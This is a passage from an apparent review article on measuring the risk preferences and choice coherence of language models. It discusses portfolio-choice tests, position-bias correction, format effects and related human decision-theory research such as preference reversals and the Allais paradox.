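The tests were given to twelve models that answer without reasoning first. Seven are open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and five are private models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

| Test | What the model faces | What earns a score of 1 | Scores |
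|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any pair of portfolios | All probability falls on the letters offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio under both letters | Both letters are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio with a higher return and less risk than the other | The better portfolio is always more likely | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Three portfolios, in separate pairs | The choices never form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
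| Continuity | A portfolio that improves in steps, against a fixed one | The preference passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A pair, then the same pair plus a third portfolio worse than both | The odds between the original two stay the same | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The perfect scores are weaker evidence of stable preferences than they look. A model can pass the monotonicity test by comparing two pairs of numbers, so passing shows a skill rather than a preference. The continuity test uses only cases where the model has already ranked the fixed portfolio between those at the start and end of the steps, so some crossing point is almost bound to appear. Completeness, as Buchanan and Foster define it, shows only that the model replies with a valid letter.

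Transitivity is more informative, because the three pairs come in separate prompts and nothing forces the answers to agree. Four models had no cycles, and most of the others had very few. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.857, so about one in seven of its testable triples formed a cycle. Results this high would be hard to explain if there were no common ranking behind the answers.

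The models did poorly on the other two tests. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 for reflexivity, and seven scored below 0.02. A score of 0.02 means that one letter gets 99% of the probability, even though the options are identical. Adding a third portfolio that nobody should want also changed the odds between the first two. Google's Gemma 4 averaged 0.122 on this test, a score that in a single comparison corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences is not.

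Both scores depend on how large a model's logit gaps are in general, so comparisons between models need care. A model that gave every portfolio in every question the same probability would score a perfect 1 on both tests. Of the twelve models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scores highest on both tests and responds most weakly to differences between portfolios. Gemma 4 responds most strongly and scores lowest. When Buchanan and Foster trained one model towards the same attitude to risk at three strengths, its independence score fell from 0.948 at the weakest to 0.496 at the strongest. A low score may therefore reflect either strong preferences or unstable ones.

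### Removing the effect of order

Buchanan and Foster computed all the scores for monotonicity, transitivity, continuity and independence from logits they had corrected for the order of the options. They presented each pair of portfolios twice, swapping the order the second time. A bias towards the letter A gives the gap between the two options' logits the same sign both times, whereas a preference for one portfolio reverses the sign. Half the difference between the two gaps therefore removes the bias and leaves the preference.

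Suppose portfolio X is option A, portfolio Y is option B, and the logit for A is 1.4 higher than the logit for B. After the swap, Y is option A, and the logit for A is still higher, by 0.6.

Preference for X = (1.4 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.4

Position effect = (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.0

At a temperature of 1, the model picks X about 80% of the time in the first order and Y about 65% of the time in the second. The majority choice flips with the order, yet the corrected figure gives a mild preference for X, equivalent to choosing it about 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues would have attributed these choices almost entirely to the model favouring "A" in both orders, and called it close to indifferent between X and Y.

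The correction can't show that the model has a preference, because any two gaps can be divided into a part that changes sign and a part that doesn't. With two measurements and two unknowns, no data are left to check the result. Calling the 0.4 a preference and the 1.0 a disturbance is therefore an interpretation. The model's actual rule may be to take the first option unless the second is clearly better. In that case the 1.0 is part of how the model chooses, and subtracting it misdescribes those choices. A user who asks once will get an answer based on 1.4 or 0.6, not on the corrected 0.4.

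The best evidence that the corrected gaps are meaningful is that they follow a pattern. For the open-weight models, a simple formula based on return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the gaps across the pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected for the purpose. Meaningless gaps would not fit the formula this closely. The selected pairs had large and varied differences in return and risk, which makes a pattern easier to see. On random pairs, the formula explained 48% to 71% of the variation, although it gave similar estimates of each model's attitude to risk.

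The position effect varies with the pairs being compared. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, it averaged 0.3 logits towards the first option on the selected pairs and about 1 logit towards the second option on random ones. The correction works even if the effect varies from pair to pair, as long as it is the same in both orders of a given pair. But an effect that changes direction with the content of the question looks less like a simple habit of choosing "A".

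The order in which two portfolios are presented has some influence on the choices that are supposed to reveal a model's attitude to risk. In their appendix, Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open-weight models chose the same letter in both orders, which means that position decided the outcome. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the model had to trade return against risk, which are the ones researchers use to infer its attitude to risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally good. These results contradict the claim in their main text that position matters only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence.

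### Risk aversion in twelve models

With the order effect removed, Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's attitude to risk. They assumed that the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

β measures how heavily a chooser weighs risk against return. A chooser with a β of zero is risk-neutral, and one with a higher β gives up more return for safety. All twelve models had a positive β. The lowest was 0.0031, for Qwen 3 8B, and the highest was nearly four times that, at 0.0114, for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B.

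The spread is large enough to change which of two portfolios a model should choose. Suppose one returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and the other returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The riskier one returns 4 points more on average, but its σ² + μ² is 739 higher (1,000 compared with 261), so it is the better choice if β is below 4/739, or 0.0054. Qwen 3 8B should therefore take the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

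Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimates for the open-weight models, describing the same portfolios in two other wordings. One was a compact list, and the other used more neutral sentences, such as "You are comparing two annual financial portfolios."

| Model | β, original wording | β, compact list | β, neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
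| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B showed nearly the same attitude to risk in every wording, so the claim that models have a stable attitude holds up well for these two, at least across these wordings. Ministral was the most risk-averse of the twelve models in the original wording but ranked exactly in the middle of the seven in both of the others. Llama 3.1 8B went from strongly risk-averse to almost neutral when a list replaced the sentences. In the choice above, it should take the safer portfolio with the original wording, the riskier one with the compact list, and the safer one again with the neutral sentences.

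The general finding of risk aversion is therefore more robust than the differences between models. Every estimate in the table is positive, though one is close to zero. The fourfold spread between models is less informative, because a change of wording can change a single model's estimate by much more than that. A bank that used the original question to choose a cautious model would have picked Ministral or Llama 3.1 8B, the two whose caution depended most on the wording. There are no such checks for the five private models.

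### Training in a known preference and measuring it

Researchers can train a known preference into a language model and see whether their method finds it. They have no such check for people, whose true attitude to risk can be known only through measurement. Buchanan and Foster ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B. They chose a value of β and calculated, for thousands of pairs of portfolios, what the gap between the logits for A and B should be for a chooser with that value. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) until its gaps matched. Finally, they measured β on pairs not used in the training.

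| β they trained for | β they measured | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (almost risk-neutral) | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 (risk-averse) | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors neither does. The first measurement is more than four standard errors from its target, and the second is more than three. The differences are tiny in practice, since the second measurement is off by just over 1%, and the first is off by 13% but both figures describe a chooser that is barely averse to risk.

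This is much stronger evidence than a high consistency score. If the method gives a high β when researchers have installed a high one and a low β when they have installed a low one, it responds to what it is supposed to measure. An earlier version of the training left the almost risk-neutral model with a noticeable position effect and a reflexivity score of only 0.606, but the corrected logits still gave a β of 0.0001. So the correction can recover a preference despite a position effect, when the model has a preference.

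However, the experiment favoured the method in several ways. The training used the same formula for V that the measurement assumes, so the trained model was bound to fit it better than a model whose choices follow some other rule. In the earlier version, the training target treated the position effect as a fixed amount added to every gap, which is the kind of effect the correction handles best. In the final version, Buchanan and Foster trained the model directly on swapped orders, identical portfolios, useless third options and cycles. Its improved scores on the matching tests show that training can remove these faults, but they can't show that the faults were obscuring a coherent preference in the untrained model.

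Success with an installed preference also doesn't show what result the method would give for a model without one. β is one estimated slope divided by another, so the calculation will nearly always return a number. A useful control would be to train a model to follow a rule unrelated to weighing risk against return, such as picking whichever portfolio has the rounder figures, and see whether the six tests detect this.

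It is also unclear how far the installed attitude extends. Buchanan and Foster tested the trained models on the same kind of portfolio question they had used for training, with single-letter answers. They may have given the models a general preference for safety, or only a precise habit for this one type of question. Finding out would require training the attitude with portfolio questions and then looking for it in other tasks, such as choosing between insurance policies or managing a budget over many steps.

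## The view that results mainly reflect how the question is put

An attitude to risk that appears in answers to one type of question may not appear in answers to another. Psychologists found this in people more than fifty years ago, and sceptics of the tests make a similar argument about language models.

### Choosing a bet and naming its price

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a small win, and the other offered a lower chance of a bigger win, with about the same average payoff. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Expected utility theory assumes that the same utilities determine both answers, so a student should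 ask more for the bet they chose. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of the 173 (73%) asked a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

Reversals also occurred when 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student discussed his answers about these two bets:

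- Bet A: an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise a loss of 150.
- Bet B: a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise a loss of 100.

Bet A averages 385 points and bet B averages 386. The student chose B all three times he saw the pair. He also priced each bet three times, asking 400 points for B every time, but 500, 650 and then 550 for A. If those prices are what the bets are worth to him, someone could sell him A for 550 points, let him swap it for B, and buy B back for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points.

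Each set of answers looks stable on its own. A researcher who only offered choices would conclude that he prefers B, and one who only asked for prices would conclude that he prefers A. Either researcher could repeat their own test and get the same result as before.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. More students chose the safer bet when the riskier one had a larger possible loss by comparison (a correlation of 0.82), but the losses had no such effect on prices. A larger prize on the riskier bet raised its price relative to the safer bet's but barely affected choices. Students in the first experiment reported equally strong preferences whether or not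 their prices later contradicted their choices, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported a series of experiments designed to "discredit" the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They wrote that the reversals, taken at face value, suggest that people aren't optimizing anything even in the simplest choices. But the reversals survived their changes to the method, as Collins and James (2015) note. Grether and another economist, James Cox, eventually made the reversals less common.

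Results like these led psychologists to argue that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. If so, the format of the question helps create the preference that the researcher records.

### Risk measures that disagree

Tests of people's attitudes to risk have a similar problem. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave 1,507 adults six tasks, including choices between lotteries, a card game and a game about inflating a balloon that might burst. Nobody came out as risk-seeking in the balloon game, but 79% did in the card game. Someone who took more risks than most people in one task was also only slightly more likely to do so in another, with correlations between tasks of 0.06 to 0.34.

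*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures in the same group of people. Scores from behavioural tasks had an average correlation of only 0.08 with each other and 0.06 with questionnaires about risk-taking. The questionnaires had a higher average correlation with each other, 0.20. Frey and colleagues nevertheless extracted a general factor of risk preference, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from scores on many different tests. The factor was also stable, with a reliability of 0.85 when 109 people repeated the measures six months later, according to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*.

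People do seem to have a lasting attitude to risk, but the evidence for it came mainly from self-reports rather than choices between lotteries. This is awkward for economists who trust choices more than self-reports. The general factor also predicted risky habits such as smoking, but the researchers measured those habits by questionnaire too, so some of the agreement may come from the shared method, as it did when classmates rated each other's courtesy and honesty.

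The strong form of the sceptical view is that a language model has no preference to measure, only answers that each format produces. A weaker form allows that a model may have a preference, but holds that no single format can isolate it. For people, the general factor supports the weaker form.

The human results show that people can choose consistently and still set prices that contradict their choices, so no number of A-or-B questions can rule out a reversal. Disagreement between formats also isn't enough to prove that a model has no preferences, unless we are willing to conclude the same about people. But the human results don't show that models reverse their preferences too, or that they would do so for the same reason. Even a model whose choices and prices conflict, as Claude Haiku 4.5's did in Alexander and Kling's water-quality survey, may not start from the largest prize when it sets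 a price.

### Seven versions of each outcome

Ajayi and colleagues varied the outcomes but kept to one format, the forced choice that Mazeika and colleagues had used to argue that large models have coherent values. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

Ajayi and colleagues took 146 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession, for example, could run from a severe slump at the bottom to a barely noticeable one at the top. They left out outcomes that differ only in amount, such as sums of money, so their results may not apply to lotteries whose prizes or probabilities change in steps.

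Ajayi and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to check the ladders, keeping a ladder only if the model chose the higher step in at least 95% of comparisons, ranked all seven steps correctly and found no strong evidence that the steps also differed in some other way. A hundred ladders remained. The last check was lenient, since only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed it and another 115 had inconclusive results but counted as acceptable. So at least 91 of the final hundred lack clear evidence that only the intended property changes from step to step.

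The main experiment paired each step with the same 30 comparison statements. Each model answered every pair 20 times, ten times in each order, for a total of about 420,000 answers per model. Each ladder and comparison statement together gave a curve of seven win rates, one per step. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity, although it allows ties.

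An average of 59.5% of curves passed across 16 configurations, some of them the same model with reasoning off and on, and scores ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when both options came from the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time. A model could therefore choose step 5 over step 4, step 4 over the comparison statement, and the comparison statement over step 5, a cycle that violates transitivity.

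Mazeika and colleagues found very few cycles in large models, but the two results are compatible. Three outcomes sampled from a long list will usually be far apart in value, which makes a cycle unlikely. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so a small disturbance can change their order. Cycles, like the position effect in Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, appear mostly in close comparisons.

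GLM-4.5 Base, which had no training as an assistant, has the lowest score, 10.1%. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from its token probabilities instead of counting its answers. In their appendix, they describe its trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which contradicts their results table, where 87.4% of its curves have a significant upward trend. Without this model, the average rises to 62.8% and the lowest score is 25.3%.

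### Model size and reasoning

Larger models were not always more coherent. Among the three GPT-5.4 models, the middle one scored highest, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0%, slightly higher than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent, but they did not test this.

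They tested six models both ways. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
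| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the main score for five of the six models, but the large gains were all in the GPT-5.4 family, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. The share of curves with a significant upward trend also decreased for every model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from curves that became flat, since a flat curve can't fall. The prompt changed too, with the reasoning version telling the model to take its time and reason before answering.

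Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but only one of the hundred ladders is about religion and only three are about personal freedom.

### What a failed curve means

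Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether a model's choices were predictable. For each ladder, they fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs and used it to predict the rest:

P(ladder statement wins) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c)

Here t is the step (1 to 7), γ_c is how easy comparison statement c is to beat, and σ converts the total into a probability. The coefficient β measures how much each step up the ladder changes the model's choices.

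The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a random trial that the ladder statement won than to a random trial that it lost. Guessing scores 50%. The average AUC was 91.8%. It fell to 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the step numbers, which is still above 50% because some comparison statements are easier to beat than others. The steps therefore affected what the models chose, and the answers weren't random. But the test doesn't check the direction of the effect. A model that reliably preferred worse outcomes would have a negative β but could still get a high AUC.

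How can choices be so predictable when two-fifths of the curves fail? Part of the answer is that the pass rule ignores the size of a fall. These invented curves show the number of wins out of 20 at each step:

| Wins at steps 1 to 7 | Result | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9, 13, 12, 17, 19 | Fails | The model favours better outcomes, with one small dip |
| 0, 20, 0, 20, 0, 20, 0 | Fails | The model's choice keeps reversing |
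| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Passes | The model answers "A" every time |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Passes | The comparison statement is always better |

The first curve fails because of one lost trial at step 5. The closest curve that never falls explains 99.8% of the variation in those seven numbers. Chance can easily produce such a dip. If a model's true probability of choosing the ladder statement is 60% at step 4 and 65% at step 5, and the 20 trials at each step are independent, the model will choose the statement in fewer trials at step 5 than at step 4 about 31% of the time.

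But the trials probably weren't independent. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. They report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Twenty trials may therefore amount to little more than two observations, one for each order of the options, and random dips should be less common than the calculation suggests. Their appendix defines several measures that would separate small dips from serious reversals, but it gives no results for them.

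Flat curves are a bigger problem. A model that always answers "A" would choose the ladder statement in ten of the 20 trials at every step, because that statement is option A in half of them. It would score 100% for strict monotonicity whatever the options said. Its accuracy within ladders would be only 50%, so the other measures would reveal the problem, but the main score would rank it above every model in the study.

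Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on scores highest. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as notably flat, and it has the smallest share of curves with a significant upward trend. Its accuracy within ladders was 98.2%, so its choices did depend on the outcomes. A model with firm priorities may have flat curves for good reason, since no improvement to a kayak should make it worth more than saving a life. But such comparisons can't test whether the model responds properly to improvements, and they still count as passes.

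The high accuracy within ladders also needs careful interpretation. Ajayi and colleagues had already removed the ladders that GPT-5.5 had difficulty ordering, which makes high scores more likely. Each model also made 42 comparisons per ladder, many of them between steps that were far apart. Models made at least one mistake in nearly half of the model-ladder combinations, so some failed curves may reflect disagreement about which step is better.

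Misordered ladders can't explain all the failures. GPT-5.4 with reasoning on ordered 85 of the 100 ladders without a mistake, the best result of any configuration, yet it failed on 1,242 of its 3,000 curves (41.4%). Even if every curve from the other 15 ladders failed, they would account for only 450 of these failures. The remaining 792 or more must come from ladders the model ordered perfectly, which means it failed on at least 31% of the curves from those ladders. Ajayi and colleagues have therefore found real inconsistency, although their main score doesn't measure how serious it is.

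### Giving the model a neutral option

Changing the format itself can have a much larger effect. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined claims that language models share the values of particular cultures. They tested five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One study used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, such as how important religion is in the respondent's life. It reversed the order of the answers and, separately, asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. The resulting shifts often exceeded one standard deviation of the national differences between people in 15 countries. Researchers using different layouts could therefore reach different conclusions about which country a model resembles.

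In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated how much they favoured each letter. There were 100 pairs for each of six cultural contrasts. Rating the letters one at a time instead of side by side significantly changed the results for three of the contrasts, and changing the number of points on the rating scale did so for five. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings significantly changed the results for three contrasts, as did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach.

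Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others, based on questions with no neutral option. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from each of two countries, covering every pairing of 11 countries in both orders, with three repetitions. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

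Khan and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its answers in response to the format. That fits the neutral-option results well, but the word "randomness" in their title doesn't, because a model that gives the same answer every time isn't answering randomly. A simple habit of favouring the first option can't explain the unequal scores on the four-point scale, because averaging over both orders would have cancelled it out. Something about the countries must have affected the answers, even if it was only a weak association from the training data.

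There are at least two possible explanations for the neutral answers. GPT-4o may have had no preference, so that the forced choice turned slight associations into an apparent ranking. Or it may have had a leaning it did not express, because its training had taught it to treat all lives as equal whenever a question allowed it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a forced choice alone would be a poor guide to what the model recommends when it is free to treat two people equally.

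The comparison with Mazeika and colleagues is also indirect. They calculated how many lives in one country the model would trade for lives in another, whereas Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of one life against one life. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this difference and accept that stable preferences may exist in narrower settings. They also warn against treating their results as proof that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

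### The strong and weak forms

These experiments support the weak form of the sceptical view. A forced choice can produce a ranking that disappears when the model is allowed to answer "no preference". A model whose choices look coherent when the outcomes are very different can also choose inconsistently when they are similar.

The strong form of this view is that each format creates its own answers, with no preference behind them. Predictable choices don't refute it, because a format could produce predictable answers by itself, and Ajayi and colleagues made all their predictions within a single format. Agreement across formats is better evidence against it. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' A-or-B choices, and the largest models' free-text answers mostly agreed with those utilities. That is hard to explain if each format creates its own answers, though the format could still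 have a large effect.

A more direct test would borrow the design that Frey and colleagues used with people. Researchers could measure many models' attitudes to risk through choices between lotteries, selling prices, ratings and advice in open text, and check whether the same models rank as more cautious each time. If they did, that would be good evidence of a preference that no single format had created. If the measures correlated as weakly as people's behavioural tasks did, at 0.08, a model's score on one set of lotteries would be almost no guide to how cautious it is elsewhere.

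## Whether a risky choice has one correct answer

A coherent but cautious agent can fail the $50 item every time. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of the payoff. The sure $50 is worth √50 = 7.07, and the 60% chance of $100 is worth 0.6 × √100 = 6. The agent takes the $50, and would prefer any sure sum above $36 to the gamble, since √36 is 6. It also takes the guaranteed $10,000 in STEER's sample question over an even chance of $25,000, because the utilities are 100 and about 79. An answer key based on average payoff marks both choices wrong, although the agent obeys all the axioms.

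The answer key is easier to defend when the stakes are small compared with the agent's wealth, because risk neutrality is then a sensible approximation. The calculation above treats the $50 as the agent's entire wealth. If the agent has $5,000 in savings and applies the square root to all its wealth, it takes the gamble on the $100, because the curve is almost straight over such a small range. It still takes the guaranteed $10,000. With $100,000 in savings, it gambles both times. But a language model has no savings and neither question mentions any, so the test-maker can't say which case applies.

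Raman and colleagues openly assume risk neutrality. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the gamble with the highest average payoff as the rational one, and describes equating utility with money as the simplest possible assumption. Stating the assumption makes the score usable, since readers can interpret it as the rate at which a model agrees with a risk-neutral chooser. The score becomes misleading when someone describes it only as "how rational the model is".

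### What can make a single answer wrong

Since one answer alone seldom violates the axioms, a test-maker who wants exactly one correct option has three ways to get it:

- State the preferences or the goal in the question.
- Impose a utility function, such as one that rises linearly with money.
- Include a dominated option, which is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none.

STEER's sample questions use all three. Some of them also ask for two choices and look for a contradiction between them.

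| What the question tests | Sample question | What fixes the answer | What the answer can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | You prefer tennis to running and running to swimming. Tennis or swimming? | Preferences stated in the text | Drawing an inference |
| Expected utility, with a goal | Which job maximizes your expected salary? | Goal stated in the text | Arithmetic |
| Expected utility, without a goal | A sure $10,000 or an even chance of $25,000? | Imposed risk neutrality | A mixture of arithmetic and attitude to risk |
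| Ignoring irrelevant options | Two phones, then a third that is worse and dearer than one of them | A dominated option rules out the third phone | Reading and comparing |
| Certainty effect | A sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, then the same prizes at a quarter of the probability | Nothing in either choice alone | Whether the two choices fit the independence axiom |
| Ambiguity | Two bets on an urn with an unknown mix of balls | Nothing in either choice alone | Whether one belief about the urn explains both bets |

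A question can also state utilities instead of dollars. In one of STEER's medical examples, treatment A has an 80% chance of a utility of 56 and a 20% chance of 0, while treatment B has a 30% chance of 124 and a 70% chance of −18. The expected utilities are 44.8 for A and 24.6 for B. These utilities already account for any dislike of risk, so A is the only correct answer under expected utility theory. For the same reason, the question doesn't measure the model's own attitude to risk.

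Questions that impose a utility function aren't always written carefully enough. STEER's sample question for loss aversion offers two card games. After the entrance fee, game Alpha leaves the player $5 ahead or $10 behind with equal probability. Game Beta leaves the player $5 ahead with 40% probability and $7 behind with 60% probability. Beta has the smaller average loss, $2.20 against $2.50, so a risk-neutral agent picks it. But an agent that counts every lost dollar double also picks Beta, and by a wider margin (−6.4 against −7.5), so the question can't detect loss aversion. A risk-neutral agent would also rather play neither game, which isn't an option.

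Pairs of choices raise a different problem because STEER requires exactly one correct option per question, and two of the four possible patterns on the certainty question satisfy the independence axiom. A test-maker can leave one correct answer by telling the model what it chose the first time, or by using average payoff, which is higher for the chance of $45 in both pairs ($36 against $30, then $9 against $7.50). But using average payoff turns a test of consistency into another test of risk neutrality.

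The question about the reflection effect doesn't test the axioms. It offers a choice between a sure gain of $50 and an even chance of gaining $100, then a choice between a sure loss of $50 and an even chance of losing $100. People tend to take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. Both options in each pair have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent between them. The human pattern also breaks none of the four axioms, because an agent with a single utility function can be cautious about gains and gamble on losses. Calling the pattern an error requires assuming that an agent should treat risky gains and risky losses alike.

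The ambiguity question uses an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "not red" than on "not black", because they know the odds of red and "not red". But the first choice makes sense only if they expect fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if they expect more. STEER's illustration wrongly presents bets on red and "not black" as the contradictory pair, although both make sense for someone who expects fewer than 30 black balls. If the scored questions contain the same error, the answer key would penalize consistent answers.

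### The Allais choices

The best-known contradiction between two risky choices comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage presented a version of it as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Q | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
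| R | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| S | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The agent chooses between P and Q, and then between R and S. Many people choose P, which makes them certain of $500,000, and then S, which gives up one chance in a hundred of winning for a much larger prize. Set u($0) at 0. Choosing P over Q means that

u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

and so 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000). Choosing S over R means exactly the opposite. No utility function allows both, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

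A cautious agent can take P and R, and a bolder one Q and S, so a test-maker who saw only the choice of P, or only the choice of S, would have no grounds for marking it wrong. Choosing both P and S is contradictory because the two pairs of options differ only in the last column of the table, where both options in a pair pay the same.

### Whether the Allais pattern is a mistake

Savage chose P and S himself when he first saw the problem. After laying out the tickets, he noticed that tickets 12 to 100 couldn't matter to either choice, changed his second answer from S to R, and wrote that he had corrected an error. He thought the axioms work like the rules of logic, and that people who see they have broken one will want to correct their choice.

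Allais thought his pattern was reasonable, and Savage's prediction did badly when psychologists tested it. Slovic and Tversky, in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), gave students the Allais and Ellsberg problems, showed them a written argument against their choices, and let them choose again. Most of those who had broken the axiom kept their answers, but they may not have grasped the argument if they only skimmed it for a few minutes.

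The philosopher Lara Buchak went further in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) and offered a theory on which the pattern is rational. In her risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements, but weights each improvement by a function r of its probability instead of by the probability itself. For a gamble with two outcomes,

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

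where p is the chance of the better outcome. An agent with r(p) = p² gives improvements less weight than their probability whenever they are uncertain. If its utility is the square root of the payoff, and we rescale so that $500,000 has a utility of 1, it values P at 1 and Q at 0.992, then R at 0.012 and S at 0.022. It chooses P and S.

The theory also changes what we can infer from the $50 item. An agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility for money values the gamble at 0.36 × $100 = $36, so it takes the $50. Under expected utility theory, the same choice would show that u($50) is at least 0.6. The choice alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent gets less from each extra dollar or cares about risk as such.

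Even Buchak's theory rules out some combinations of choices for a given function r. With r(p) = p², an agent that takes STEER's sure $30 must also take the 25% chance of $30, because dividing both probabilities by four divides both weights by sixteen. Other functions r allow the human pattern. A test-maker who accepted the theory would therefore need to observe many choices to find out which r a model followed before calling any choice inconsistent.

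In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to follow, with money at stake. The participants then chose between lotteries. Where their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, they could revise the choices, give up the axiom or leave the conflict alone. Many endorsed the axioms and then revised their choices to fit. This supports Savage's view for those people, who evidently regarded their first choices as mistakes. It doesn't show that people who reject an axiom, or who leave the conflict alone after seeing it, are irrational.

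A result of this kind can show whether an agent accepts the independence axiom, the standard the test-maker is using to judge it, and so whether it is fair to call the agent's answer a mistake. The result cannot make the axiom a correct or incorrect standard.

### Newcomb's problem

Agents can also disagree about a choice when they agree on what the prizes are worth. In Newcomb's problem, box A contains $1,000 and box B contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take box B alone or both boxes. A highly reliable predictor has already set the contents of box B, putting in the million only if it expected the agent to take box B alone.

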